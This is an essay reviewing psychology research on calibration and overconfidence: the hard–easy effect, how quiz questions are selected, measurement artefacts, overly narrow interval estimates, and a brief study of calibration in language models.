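Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein offered people bets to test whether they meant "certain" literally, and people were willing to risk money on their certainty. Suppose, to invent some stakes, that a woman wins $1 for each of her certain answers that is right and pays $100 for each that is wrong. If she really is certain, she expects to win $1 every time. If she is right 80% of the time, she loses an average of $19.20 per answer. Her willingness to bet makes it harder to dismiss her claim of 100% confidence as a figure of speech, and the example shows how a bad credence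 about a settled fact could cost her money.

Certainty can also be well founded. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an exam in which 20 students divided their probability among four possible answers to each of 20 questions. Students assigned all of it to one answer 77% of the time, and 98.7% of those answers were correct. The exam covered a course they had taken, and they presumably knew most of the material well.

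### When people know almost nothing

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff looked for tasks on which people could do little better than guess. In one, people looked at small sketches and said whether a European or an Asian child had drawn each one. They got 53% right. In another, people studied stock market charts and predicted whether each stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. They got 47% right. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, neither group showed any sign of calibration, in that more confident answers were not more likely to be correct.

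Fischhoff and Slovic ran a version of the stock task in which the outcomes were already settled. They chose stocks that had risen or fallen by at least a dollar between 14 February and 19 March 1975, and showed people charts ending on 14 February. The participants thought they were forecasting prices, but the experimenters already knew the outcomes. The task with children's drawings is a clearer example of a question about a settled fact, since each child had already made the drawing in one continent or the other.

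Fischhoff and Slovic wanted to know whether a little practice would make people more overconfident. One group first studied examples with the right answers marked, while another studied examples without the answers. The table shows how each group did on new cases. Guessing would get 33% right on the horse-racing task, which had three options, and 50% on the other tasks, which had two.

| Task | Unmarked examples: correct | Unmarked examples: confidence | Marked examples: correct | Marked examples: confidence |
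|---|---|---|---|---|
| European or American handwriting | 53% | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Benign or malignant ulcers | 59% | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Stock prices | 44% | 67% | 49% | 64% |
| Horse races | 39% | 65% | 42% | 60% |
| Children's drawings | 52% | 68% | 54% | 67% |

Without marked examples, people were about 65% confident on almost every task, no matter how badly they did. On the last three tasks, they learned very little from the marked examples and remained overconfident.

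In the handwriting experiment, everyone saw samples of the same Latin sentence. Fischhoff and Slovic had picked specimens that earlier students could barely tell apart, so they were surprised when five minutes with ten marked specimens raised accuracy from 53% to 77%. Lichtenstein and colleagues report similar figures, 51% without marked examples and 71% with them. The group that saw marked examples also had a much better calibration curve, and its higher accuracy justified its greater confidence.

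Fischhoff and Slovic tested whether people are confident on impossible tasks because they assume an experimenter would not set one. They repeated the drawings task with a warning that it might well be impossible, and told people not to hesitate to say 0.5 every time if they felt totally uncertain. Average confidence fell by only about five points, and just 6 of 76 people did so. More recently, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint study by two research teams with opposing views, gave 942 US adults new tasks on which performance was ostensibly random, and found robust relationships between people's confidence on different tasks. Some of the confidence in such experiments therefore seems to depend more on the person than on the question.

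The drawings are a good test of the doubter's rule that no number between 0 and 1 can be better than another when the answer is already fixed. The people who saw unmarked examples had an average confidence of 0.677 and got 52.3% right. If their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, their Brier score was at least 0.27, because saying 0.677 every time would score that much and any variation would make the score worse. Saying 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. So 0.5 was a better credence, on average, than the ones people gave, even though each drawing's origin was already fixed.

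### Writing down the case against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people are overconfident because, once they lean towards an answer, they look for reasons to support it and neglect reasons against it. In their first experiment, 73 people answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both options, and rate the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. The two sets of questions were equally difficult, judging by earlier participants' scores. Writing down reasons improved calibration markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given a confidence of 0.9 or above.

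This could have been because people worked harder, since they spent about three minutes per question on average. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested that explanation. After choosing an answer, one group wrote down the best reason supporting it, another wrote down the best reason against it, and a third wrote down one of each. The only group that improved significantly was the one that wrote only a reason against their answer. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, probably because people were already thinking of one.

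The group that wrote both kinds of reason didn't improve, which is harder to explain because they too had to think of a contrary reason. Koriat and colleagues noticed that this group's contrary reasons were often weak, and sometimes only qualified the supporting reason. Another 44 people who wrote a reason for each option before choosing didn't improve either. So considering both sides does not necessarily make people well calibrated.

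The written reasons from the first experiment give some more direct evidence. People's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose, and at zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Even after writing down a strong case for the other option, people paid little attention to it when deciding how sure to be.

Practice is unlikely to explain the results, although everyone answered the ordinary questions first and might have improved by the later task. In the second experiment, calibration showed no trend across three successive sets of ordinary questions.

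This experiment helps support premise (2), that scores separate better credences from worse ones. The experimenters told nobody whether the Sabines lived in Rome or India. People who wrote down contrary reasons could use only what they already knew, yet their credences fitted the truth better. Throughout the scale, a person's credence can be too high for the evidence they remember, and they can discover this before they learn the answer.

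### Better and worse judges

Yates and colleagues gave two-choice questions to 62 people in Beijing, 44 in Michigan and 92 in Japan. One question asked whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. The typical participant got 69% of the answers right in China and 65.5% in both the United States and Japan, and the difference between China and Japan was statistically significant. The groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly, with typical scores of 0.221 in China, 0.212 in the United States and 0.209 in Japan.

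The Chinese and American groups had similar total scores but different strengths. The typical Chinese participant was overconfident by 13 points and the typical American by 7. But the Chinese group was better at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and this roughly made up for their worse calibration. The overall scores therefore don't support the conclusion that the Americans had better credences, though calibration alone would suggest it.

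Individuals in the same data differed widely. In China 71% of people beat 0.25, the score anyone can get by guessing at random and always saying 50%, as did 64% in the United States and 77% in Japan. The rest would have scored at least as well by guessing this way. They may have known some of the answers, but they lost too much by being confident in wrong ones. Some of them were probably just unlucky on a short test. In a separate study of training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that about a third of participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training began.

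Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study of experts used a much longer test of 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. They compared 12 people with no training in probability judgment with eight researchers, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. The untrained people were 74% confident on average and got 68% right. They claimed certainty for 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were correct. The experts claimed certainty for 8% of theirs, and 97% of those were correct.

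The experts were nevertheless no better calibrated overall. They got 75% of the answers right but were only 68% confident, and all eight were underconfident. The 19 Oregon Research Institute employees in the earlier experiment had been a similar mix of psychologists, assistants and secretaries, but they knew nothing about calibration research and had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts had learned from calibration research to lower their credences, but had lowered them too far.

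## Harder questions, overconfidence and how questions are chosen

The eight experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study were underconfident, but their knowledge of calibration research may not be the only reason. They also got more answers right than the untrained people. Researchers measure difficulty by the share of answers that people get wrong, so the test was easier for the experts, and the hard–easy effect may have contributed to their underconfidence.

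If the same people can be overconfident on one quiz and underconfident on another, a researcher could get either result by choosing the right quiz. This casts doubt on the claim that people are overconfident about general knowledge, and makes it less clear what it means to call someone well calibrated.

### Easy and hard questions

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a test that 50 psychology graduate students took. The researchers picked out the students with the best and worst scores, and the questions that the most and fewest students got right. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst students were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. In the other two combinations, average confidence was close to accuracy. The worst students got 85% of the easy questions right with an average confidence of 82%, and the best students got 69% of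 the hard questions right with an average confidence of 71%.

The researchers worried that mixing easy and hard questions in one long test had produced these results. So they gave 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy ones to another 45, and got essentially the same curves as before. This fits the pattern across their 16 experiments, in which average confidence rose with accuracy, but not by as much.

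The difficulty of the questions seemed to affect calibration more than their subject or who answered them. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% of each set right. They were no better calibrated on psychology, although Lichtenstein and colleagues had thought that experts might have a better sense of the limits of their knowledge in their own field. On questions of matched difficulty, the graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the researchers' usual volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates.

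### How a quiz can make a calibrated person overconfident

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed in 1991 that overconfidence comes mainly from how researchers choose questions. Their argument starts with a theory of how people arrive at a confidence level.

Suppose a woman has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. She first searches her memory for the answer. If she remembers that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 people and Bonn more than 290,000, she picks Bonn and says she is 100% confident. (Her memory may be wrong, so some of her "certain" answers will be too.)

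If she can't remember, she thinks of a *reference class*, a larger group that contains both cities, such as all the cities in Germany. She then looks for a *cue*, a fact that tends to go with having more inhabitants. One cue is having a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top league. Among West German cities with over 100,000 people in the 1988/89 season, a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the woman's own estimate of this percentage, learned from experience, the *cue validity*. If only one of the two cities has a team, she picks that city and gives the cue validity as her confidence.

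The football cue doesn't help with Heidelberg and Bonn, because neither had a team. She then tries other cues, such as whether only one of the cities is a state capital or whether one has a shorter licence-plate code. She stops at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities. If none does, she guesses and says 50%.

Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people's cue validities are about right on average, at least for things they have a lot of experience with. They admit this is a bold assumption. If it is true, the woman will be well calibrated over all pairs of German cities. In 100 pairs where only one city has a team, she will say 91% every time and be right about 91 times.

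One of her nine or so mistakes might be about Leverkusen and Essen. Leverkusen had a team and Essen didn't, but Essen was about four times as large. A quiz writer would probably like that question, because the answer is surprising. Suppose the writer makes a quiz from all nine pairs she gets wrong and nine that she gets right. She is still 91% confident in every answer, but she gets only half right. A researcher who gave her this quiz would find 41 points of overconfidence, although her beliefs about German cities haven't changed. If the writer had used only pairs she gets right, she would have looked underconfident.

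Gigerenzer and colleagues could not find a single study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a class of questions and drawn from it at random. They suspected that quizzes contained too many questions like whether New York or Rome is further north, which almost everyone gets wrong. (It is Rome.)

They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with over 100,000 people, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 other people and a new random sample of cities.

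| Experiment | Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second | General knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Overconfidence almost disappeared on the random city pairs. In the first experiment, answers that students called certain were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on the city pairs. The experimenters also warned half the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance. The warning had no detectable effect on confidence, and the prize made the students slightly more confident.

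The theory also explains why people can be overconfident in their answers and still estimate their total score correctly. People estimate their total from how they did on similar quizzes, which tend to contain awkward questions. Their estimates should therefore be about right for an ordinary quiz and too low for randomly drawn questions. Both predictions held, and on the random city pairs, students in the first experiment underestimated their score by about nine in every 50 questions.

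I don't think this clears people of all blame for their overconfidence on ordinary quizzes.

The students' accurate estimates of their general-knowledge scores suggest that they knew the quiz was hard, which gave them a reason to lower their confidence in each answer. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 people estimated that some of their "100% confident" answers were wrong. Most of them explained afterwards that they were certain of each answer, but knew that a few were wrong and couldn't tell which. So the choice of questions may explain why their credences were too high, but it doesn't show that those credences were the best response to what they knew.

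The theory competes with the idea that people are overconfident because they neglect reasons against their answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, writing down a contrary reason reduced overconfidence by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A 1982 replication by Fischhoff and MacGregor found no effect. So the evidence that considering contrary reasons reduces overconfidence is weaker than Koriat and colleagues' first experiment suggested.

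### Selection or difficulty?

The random city pairs were also much easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard–easy effect could explain the result without the theory of cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the students were just as overconfident on those. But picking pairs because many people got them wrong makes the set both harder and less representative, so this check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

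In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky tried harder questions with random sampling, drawing pairs of American states and asking which ranked higher on some attribute. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) report in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that people were 75% confident about which state had more people and were right 68% of the time. On voting rates and education levels, people were right only about half the time and were even more overconfident.

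Brenner and colleagues also cite about 25 sets of results from questions that researchers had drawn at random. Confidence matched accuracy on average, but the hard–easy effect remained. People were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or fewer right, by an average of 7 points, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right, by an average of 5 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that this pattern would not appear with random sampling. They could reply that their theory predicts good calibration only on familiar subjects, and that few people have much experience of state voting rates. But this makes the theory harder to test, unless someone can say in advance which subjects are familiar enough.

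*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises Griffin and Tversky's own explanation, which is that people pay too much attention to the *strength* of evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and too little to its *weight*, such as how credible the writer is. Suppose you know a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but you have no idea which side. If you see four heads in five tosses, you should be 77% confident that it favours heads. If you see 19 heads in 33 tosses, you should be 88% confident. The first result looks more impressive because 80% of the tosses were heads, compared with 58% in the second. Someone who went mainly by these percentages would be too confident after five tosses and not confident enough after 33. Hard questions might produce overconfidence in the same way, if people often have striking but unreliable evidence about them.

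Brenner and colleagues also questioned whether people are better at judging frequencies than single cases. They gave 39 students a short description of personality and asked them to predict how other students had answered questions such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Some predicted the answers of one person, while others estimated the percentage of people with that personality who had given each answer. The two groups gave almost the same numbers and were equally overconfident. Their estimates averaged 72.1%, but only 59.6% of their predictions were right. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) likewise argue that judgments of frequency can have large, systematic biases. Gigerenzer's students may have estimated their scores well because they were drawing on experience of earlier quizzes, rather than because frequencies are easier to judge.

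### How errors in measurement produce the effect

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that both sides had accepted the hard–easy effect too uncritically. They describe three ways the effect could arise even if harder questions don't make anyone's thinking worse.

One is the *scale-end effect*. On the usual scale from 50% to 100%, a person who is purely guessing should say 50%, so random errors can only make her stated confidence too high. If she knows every answer, she should say 100%, and errors can only make it too low. Random errors therefore look like overconfidence on very hard tests and underconfidence on very easy ones.

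Another is *linear dependency*, which arises because researchers use the same accuracy figure to judge how hard a test was and to calculate overconfidence, by subtracting it from average confidence. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented cases, which could be four people taking tests. All four are perfectly calibrated, with true average confidence and true accuracy both at 75%. The only error is luck, which raises or lowers their measured accuracy by five points.

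| Person | Confidence | True accuracy | Luck | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | −5 | 70% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | −5 | 70% | +5 |

The correlation between measured accuracy and apparent overconfidence is −1, a perfect hard–easy effect, even though nobody is actually overconfident or underconfident. Luck of this size is common, because someone with a true accuracy of 75% will typically score about four points above or below that on a 100-question test.

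In 1999, Klayman and three colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the questions into two halves, using one to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. A person's luck on one half doesn't predict their luck on the other, so the false correlation disappears. When they did this for eight topics, they no longer found a significant hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues' separate hard and easy tests also largely avoid the problem, provided that they used earlier participants' answers to decide which questions were hard. But scale-end effects could still have influenced the results of those tests, and the hard test may have contained many misleading questions.

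The last of the three is *regression*. Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related. If you pick the tests with the lowest accuracy, their average confidence will usually be less extreme than their accuracy, so people will look overconfident. For the same reason, people will look underconfident on the tests with the highest accuracy.

Brenner and colleagues object that regression can't explain overconfidence across a whole test, because average confidence minus the share of correct answers is the same however a researcher draws the graph. This is right, but it defends the finding of overconfidence in general, not the hard–easy effect. Harvey (1997) similarly complains that people who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to be talking about something other than what psychologists set out to explain.

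A hard–easy effect can also come from sensible caution. Suppose a woman usually gets 75% on quizzes and can't tell how hard today's quiz is. She can reasonably expect about 75%, but she will be overconfident if the quiz is hard and underconfident if it is easy. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, found a similar pattern when 410 people estimated their chances of succeeding at anagrams. People were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. The paper argues that people respond to doubt and experience roughly rationally, but that this can still leave them with lasting biases.

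### What survives the corrections

Juslin and colleagues reviewed the results available to them in 1998 from two-choice general-knowledge tests. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the study's researchers reported defining a class and drawing from it at random.

| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people tested | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
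| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

Average confidence was the same for selected and representative questions, as Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts, so the difference in overconfidence came from accuracy. To check whether selected questions produce more overconfidence only because they are harder, Juslin and colleagues compared sets of both kinds with the same accuracy, below 70%. Accuracy averaged 65% for both kinds, but overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on representative ones. This contradicts Brenner and colleagues' view that random sampling makes no difference once we allow for difficulty. The 5 points on representative questions also conflict with Gigerenzer and colleagues' prediction of no overconfidence, though measurement errors could explain some of them.

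Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they allowed for scale-end effects and linear dependency, it fell by only 2 points, which was not statistically different from zero. They concluded that little remained of the hard–easy effect, but their margin of error included a fall of more than 4 points. They warn that applying several corrections together can compound mistakes. In 1997, Budescu, Wallsten and Au had also corrected for random error in people's responses, and Juslin and colleagues list their study among those that found overconfidence on hard questions.

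Juslin and colleagues set a demanding test by requiring a real bias towards overconfidence to appear at most levels of difficulty. They found no study with representative questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident. This is good evidence against the idea that people always exaggerate what they know, but weaker evidence against Griffin and Tversky's theory, which predicts underconfidence in some cases.

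When Juslin and colleagues sorted the tests by average confidence instead of accuracy, the hard–easy effect was no longer detectable. Overconfidence stayed close to zero on representative questions and at a fairly steady, higher level on selected ones. This may be the most useful result in the review, because someone who wants to adjust another person's credence will know how confident that person is, but usually won't know how hard the question is.

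### The hard–easy effect in language models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in 11 AI models from 2024 and 2025, since overtaken by newer ones. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, but all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science questions.

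These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a new one called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The model estimates the age at which the person died, then gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official US life tables. Because they didn't need to count right and wrong answers, chance errors in measured accuracy could not create a false hard–easy effect.

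The effect was still large. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The limits of the probability scale may explain part of this, since a probability near 10% leaves more room for overestimates than underestimates.

Five of the models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their scores averaged 54.2%. The other six models had an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%. The two groups answered the same questions and made almost equally good estimates, so the questions can't explain their difference in calibration. The confidence of one older model, Claude Haiku 3, hardly changed with difficulty, while that of DeepSeek-R1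 changed almost as much as it should have.

### A judge and a set of questions

Lichtenstein and colleagues call calibration essentially a property of individuals. The LifeEval results partly support this, because some judges are better calibrated than others on the same questions. But the woman who knows about German football teams is well calibrated on random pairs of cities and badly overconfident on the quiz writer's selection, so whether she is well calibrated depends on which questions she is asked.

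The results of a single calibration test can depend on whether the items are analyzed together or separately. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which five people listened to words through noise and rated their confidence in what they had heard. All five looked well calibrated over the whole set of words, but when the experimenter analyzed each word separately, they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about words that were easy.

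A single question belongs to many sets. The question about Leverkusen and Essen belongs to the set of all pairs of large West German cities, the pairs in which only one city has a football team, and the questions a quiz writer might find amusing. The woman's 91% is well calibrated for the second set and much too high for the third. Nothing in the question determines which set to use. Brenner and colleagues raise a similar objection to representative sampling, since it is unclear what population of questions would represent a whole field of knowledge. Researchers can list every large city in West Germany, but they have no such list for general knowledge.

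Essen was larger, so her credence of 0.91 in Leverkusen gets a poor Brier score of 0.83 whichever set we put the question in. But whether that credence is calibrated also depends on the other questions in the set. So someone who says their credence about a training method is calibrated has to say which other questions they would group with it.

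## Ranges for fixed quantities

People were overconfident by only about one point on average on two-choice questions that researchers drew at random. They do much worse when the answer is a number, such as the length of the Nile, and they have to say how far off they might be. Researchers usually ask for a range that the person is, say, 90% sure contains the true figure. The Nile already has a length, so such a range expresses a credence about a settled fact. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that one can always reword a question about a quantity as a true-or-false statement, such as "the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million".

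Some experimenters ask for more than two values. For Brazil, a woman might give five figures, which she thinks the truth has a 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% chance of falling below. After she does this for many quantities, researchers can calculate two measures. The *surprise rate* is the share of true values that fall outside her lowest and highest figures, and with these figures it should be 2%. The *interquartile index* is the share that fall between her 25% and 75% figures, and it should be 50%.

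### Nearly half the answers were surprises

The best-known experiment of this kind circulated as a rough draft from 1969. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa tested students on courses at Harvard Business School who all knew the basics of decision analysis. How sure the students were supposed to be made little difference to their surprise rate. It was 46% for students who gave 1% and 99% figures, and 40% for those who gave 0.1% and 99.9% figures, which should have produced surprises 0.2% of the time. For a further group, who gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, 47% of the true values fell outside the range.

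Alpert and Raiffa then gave other students ten questions, a long report on their results, and some exhortation ("For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"). On ten new questions, the surprise rate fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another. In Schaefer and Borcherding's study, it fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions with feedback. Even after training, people had several times the intended number of surprises.

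For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa replaced the lowest and highest figures with ones calculated from the middle three. This didn't reduce the surprises, so the middle figures, like the extreme ones, were too close together. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle range contained half of the probability. Most of those who changed their ranges made them narrower, and the surprise rate was 47%.

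Later researchers have mostly asked for a single 90% range. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that these ranges typically contain the truth between 30% and 60% of the time. An earlier paper with the same main title (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The shortfall varies too much from case to case to be fixed by stretching everybody's ranges to two and a half times their width. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), takes the research to show that no mathematical correction works consistently.

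### The same knowledge in two formats

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards reported in 1975 that most of these surprises disappear if the experimenter supplies the values and people supply the probabilities. They asked five groups of seven to nine students about 20 quantities. Two groups gave values as described above, one working with probabilities and the other with odds. The other three groups saw five values for each quantity and judged how likely the true value was to be higher than each one, such as how probable it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973.

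| What people supplied | Interquartile index (ideal 50%) | Surprise rate (ideal 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Values, for stated probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values, for stated odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities, for stated values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds, for stated values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale, for stated values | 31% | 20% |

The groups were small, and the supplied values may have helped them. Someone who vaguely thought Canada had 60 million people would learn something from seeing that all five values were much lower.

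Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found a similar contrast in 1999 and called it *format dependence*. People's confidence can be fairly realistic when they judge whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but when they give ranges they are 100% sure of, those ranges often contain only about 40% of the true values. Soll and Klayman, who asked about facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, also found much less overconfidence with two-choice questions than with ranges.

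*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports a better-controlled comparison. Twenty students gave 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of countries chosen at random from a list of 188. Another twenty students saw those same ranges and judged how probable it was that each contained the true figure. The second group was overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the first. But when they then gave their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

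This design removes the most obvious objections. The supplied ranges came from other students who didn't know the answers, so they were a poor source of hints. The countries were a random sample, so a quiz writer's taste for surprising answers can't explain the result. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments in which overconfidence almost vanished when people judged ranges instead of making their own.

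It is therefore hard to say what a person's credence is. Suppose a woman says she is certain that Burma's population lies between two figures, and an hour later, having learned nothing new, gives the same range a probability of 60%. The second number will usually score better, so the example does not undermine premise (2) of the argument from trivia, that scores separate better credences from worse. But the claim that people are wildly overconfident about quantities applies to ranges they come up with themselves, and a correction for someone's 90% range could badly overcorrect a probability that the same person gave directly.

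### Why people make their ranges too narrow

Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to how few examples people can remember. Suppose a man has to give a range that is sure to contain Burma's population, and he knows the populations of only three other Asian countries. He uses the smallest and largest of the three as the ends of his range. If he has no reason to think Burma is larger or smaller than the others, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so half the time it will be first or last and fall outside his range. Even if he remembered seven countries, it would fall outside a quarter of the time.

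Suppose a woman who remembers three different Asian countries sees his range. Each of her countries also has an even chance of lying inside it, so if she gives the share that do as her probability, she will say 50% on average, which is right. Neither of them has reasoned in a biased way from what they remember, but only he has made the serious mistake of treating three countries as if they were the whole of Asia. If she had remembered the same three as he did, she would have said 100%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that some overlap in what people remember could explain the 10 points of overconfidence that remained in their second group.

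The same thing happens with narrower ranges. The few countries a person remembers usually vary less than the whole continent, and their middle value usually differs from the continent's. Hansson and colleagues calculated that, with a sample of four, the first error alone would reduce the success rate of a 50% range to 39%, and both together would reduce it to 34%. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) uses the same model to explain why asking for ranges produces more overconfidence than other mathematically equivalent formats.

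Small samples can't be the whole explanation. In 1973 Brown gave 31 people a long run of past figures with each of 14 questions. When asked for the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarter's figure from March 1962 to June 1970. Their surprise rate was still 42%. On 11 of the questions, they would have had no surprises if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their range. Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that the participants must have relied heavily on mistaken knowledge of their own.

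Another explanation is *anchoring*, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. Pitz suspected something like this when six people chose among bets based on ranges they had made a few days earlier. They strongly preferred to bet that the truth lay in the middle section, although they had made it too narrow for this to be a good bet. But anchoring would also seem to predict more surprises when people give the middle values first, and Selvidge found fewer: 8%, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first. Perhaps people have a best guess in mind whichever they write down first, in which case changing the order isn't much of a test of anchoring.

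In the 1990s, Yaniv and Foster offered a different kind of explanation, that people want their ranges to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second contains the price, but many people would still prefer the first because it is much more informative. On this account, people narrow their ranges partly to be helpful, so the ranges don't show exactly what they believe. When people are asked how many of their ranges contain the truth, they usually give a number between their target and the actual count, so they seem to be partly aware that their ranges are too narrow.

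It would have to be a strong habit, though, because McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect to miss about four questions out of 40, and the participants missed roughly 24.

### What experts do better

Those people were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 professionals from the information technology industry. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, which wasn't a reliable difference. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset that advantage. On questions about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts did a little better, at 43% against 36%.

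These results don't fit the small-sample explanation well, since experts presumably remember more examples and should therefore have fewer surprises. Yaniv and Foster's account fits the results better. In the house example, a good estate agent would give the narrower range.

Another 136 students tried to predict the results on percentages. They expected about 75% of the experts' ranges to contain the truth, and 48% of the novices'. They were roughly right about novices but much too optimistic about experts. Physicists' published error bars have often been too narrow as well. Some professionals do far better. In a 1982 study, auditors gave 98% ranges for account balances, and 93% of the ranges contained the true figure. The auditors had also received detailed training in expressing probabilities and a chance to revise their answers, so their knowledge of accounting may not fully explain their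 results.

### A probability for every possible value

If people are better at giving probabilities than at giving values, an experimenter could divide the whole scale into sections and ask how likely the answer is to fall in each. The experimenter then works out a 90% range from these probabilities, so the person never has to choose a low or high value. Haran proposed this method in a dissertation and found that it reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it.

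Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, used the method to find out what people fail to account for. They asked 594 people questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. The answer is uncertain because commutes vary between workers and because most people don't know much about commutes in Philadelphia. A calibrated person therefore has to spread their probability more widely than the real commutes are spread, to allow for their own ignorance.

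The researchers measured how concentrated the probability was on a scale from 0 (equal amounts in every section) to 1 (everything in a single section). Across five topics, the real figures had an average concentration of 0.40 and people's answers had 0.44. To be calibrated, people would have needed 0.24. They had a fair idea of how much commutes vary but made no allowance for being wrong about them, and they were overconfident by about 10 points. Telling some participants the true median for each city helped them put their probability in the right place, but they spread it no more narrowly than people who hadn't been told, so the amount they knew had almost no effect on how sure they were. Soll and colleagues conclude that people are aware of their ignorance but don't build it into their answers. The published version, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), reports the same from four experiments.

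A question about the year of Mozart's birth involves only the second kind of uncertainty, people's own ignorance, since he was born only once. If people neglect their ignorance here too, they will have little reason to spread their probability over many years. But they may think about a single fact differently from how they think about a random worker. Soll and colleagues suspect that people would ask themselves how much they know about Mozart.

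Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that Haran's method makes people less sure. A form with eight or ten boxes may prompt people to assign some probability to every box, even those for outcomes they think impossible, which would widen their ranges without changing what they believe. In ten experiments, participants first gave a best guess, such as how many points a football team would score in a coming game. Some then gave a probability for every section of the scale, and afterwards everyone said how confident they were in their guess. Hu and Simmons expected the exercise to lower confidence, but it usually raised confidence, apparently because dividing up the probability reinforced what people already believed.

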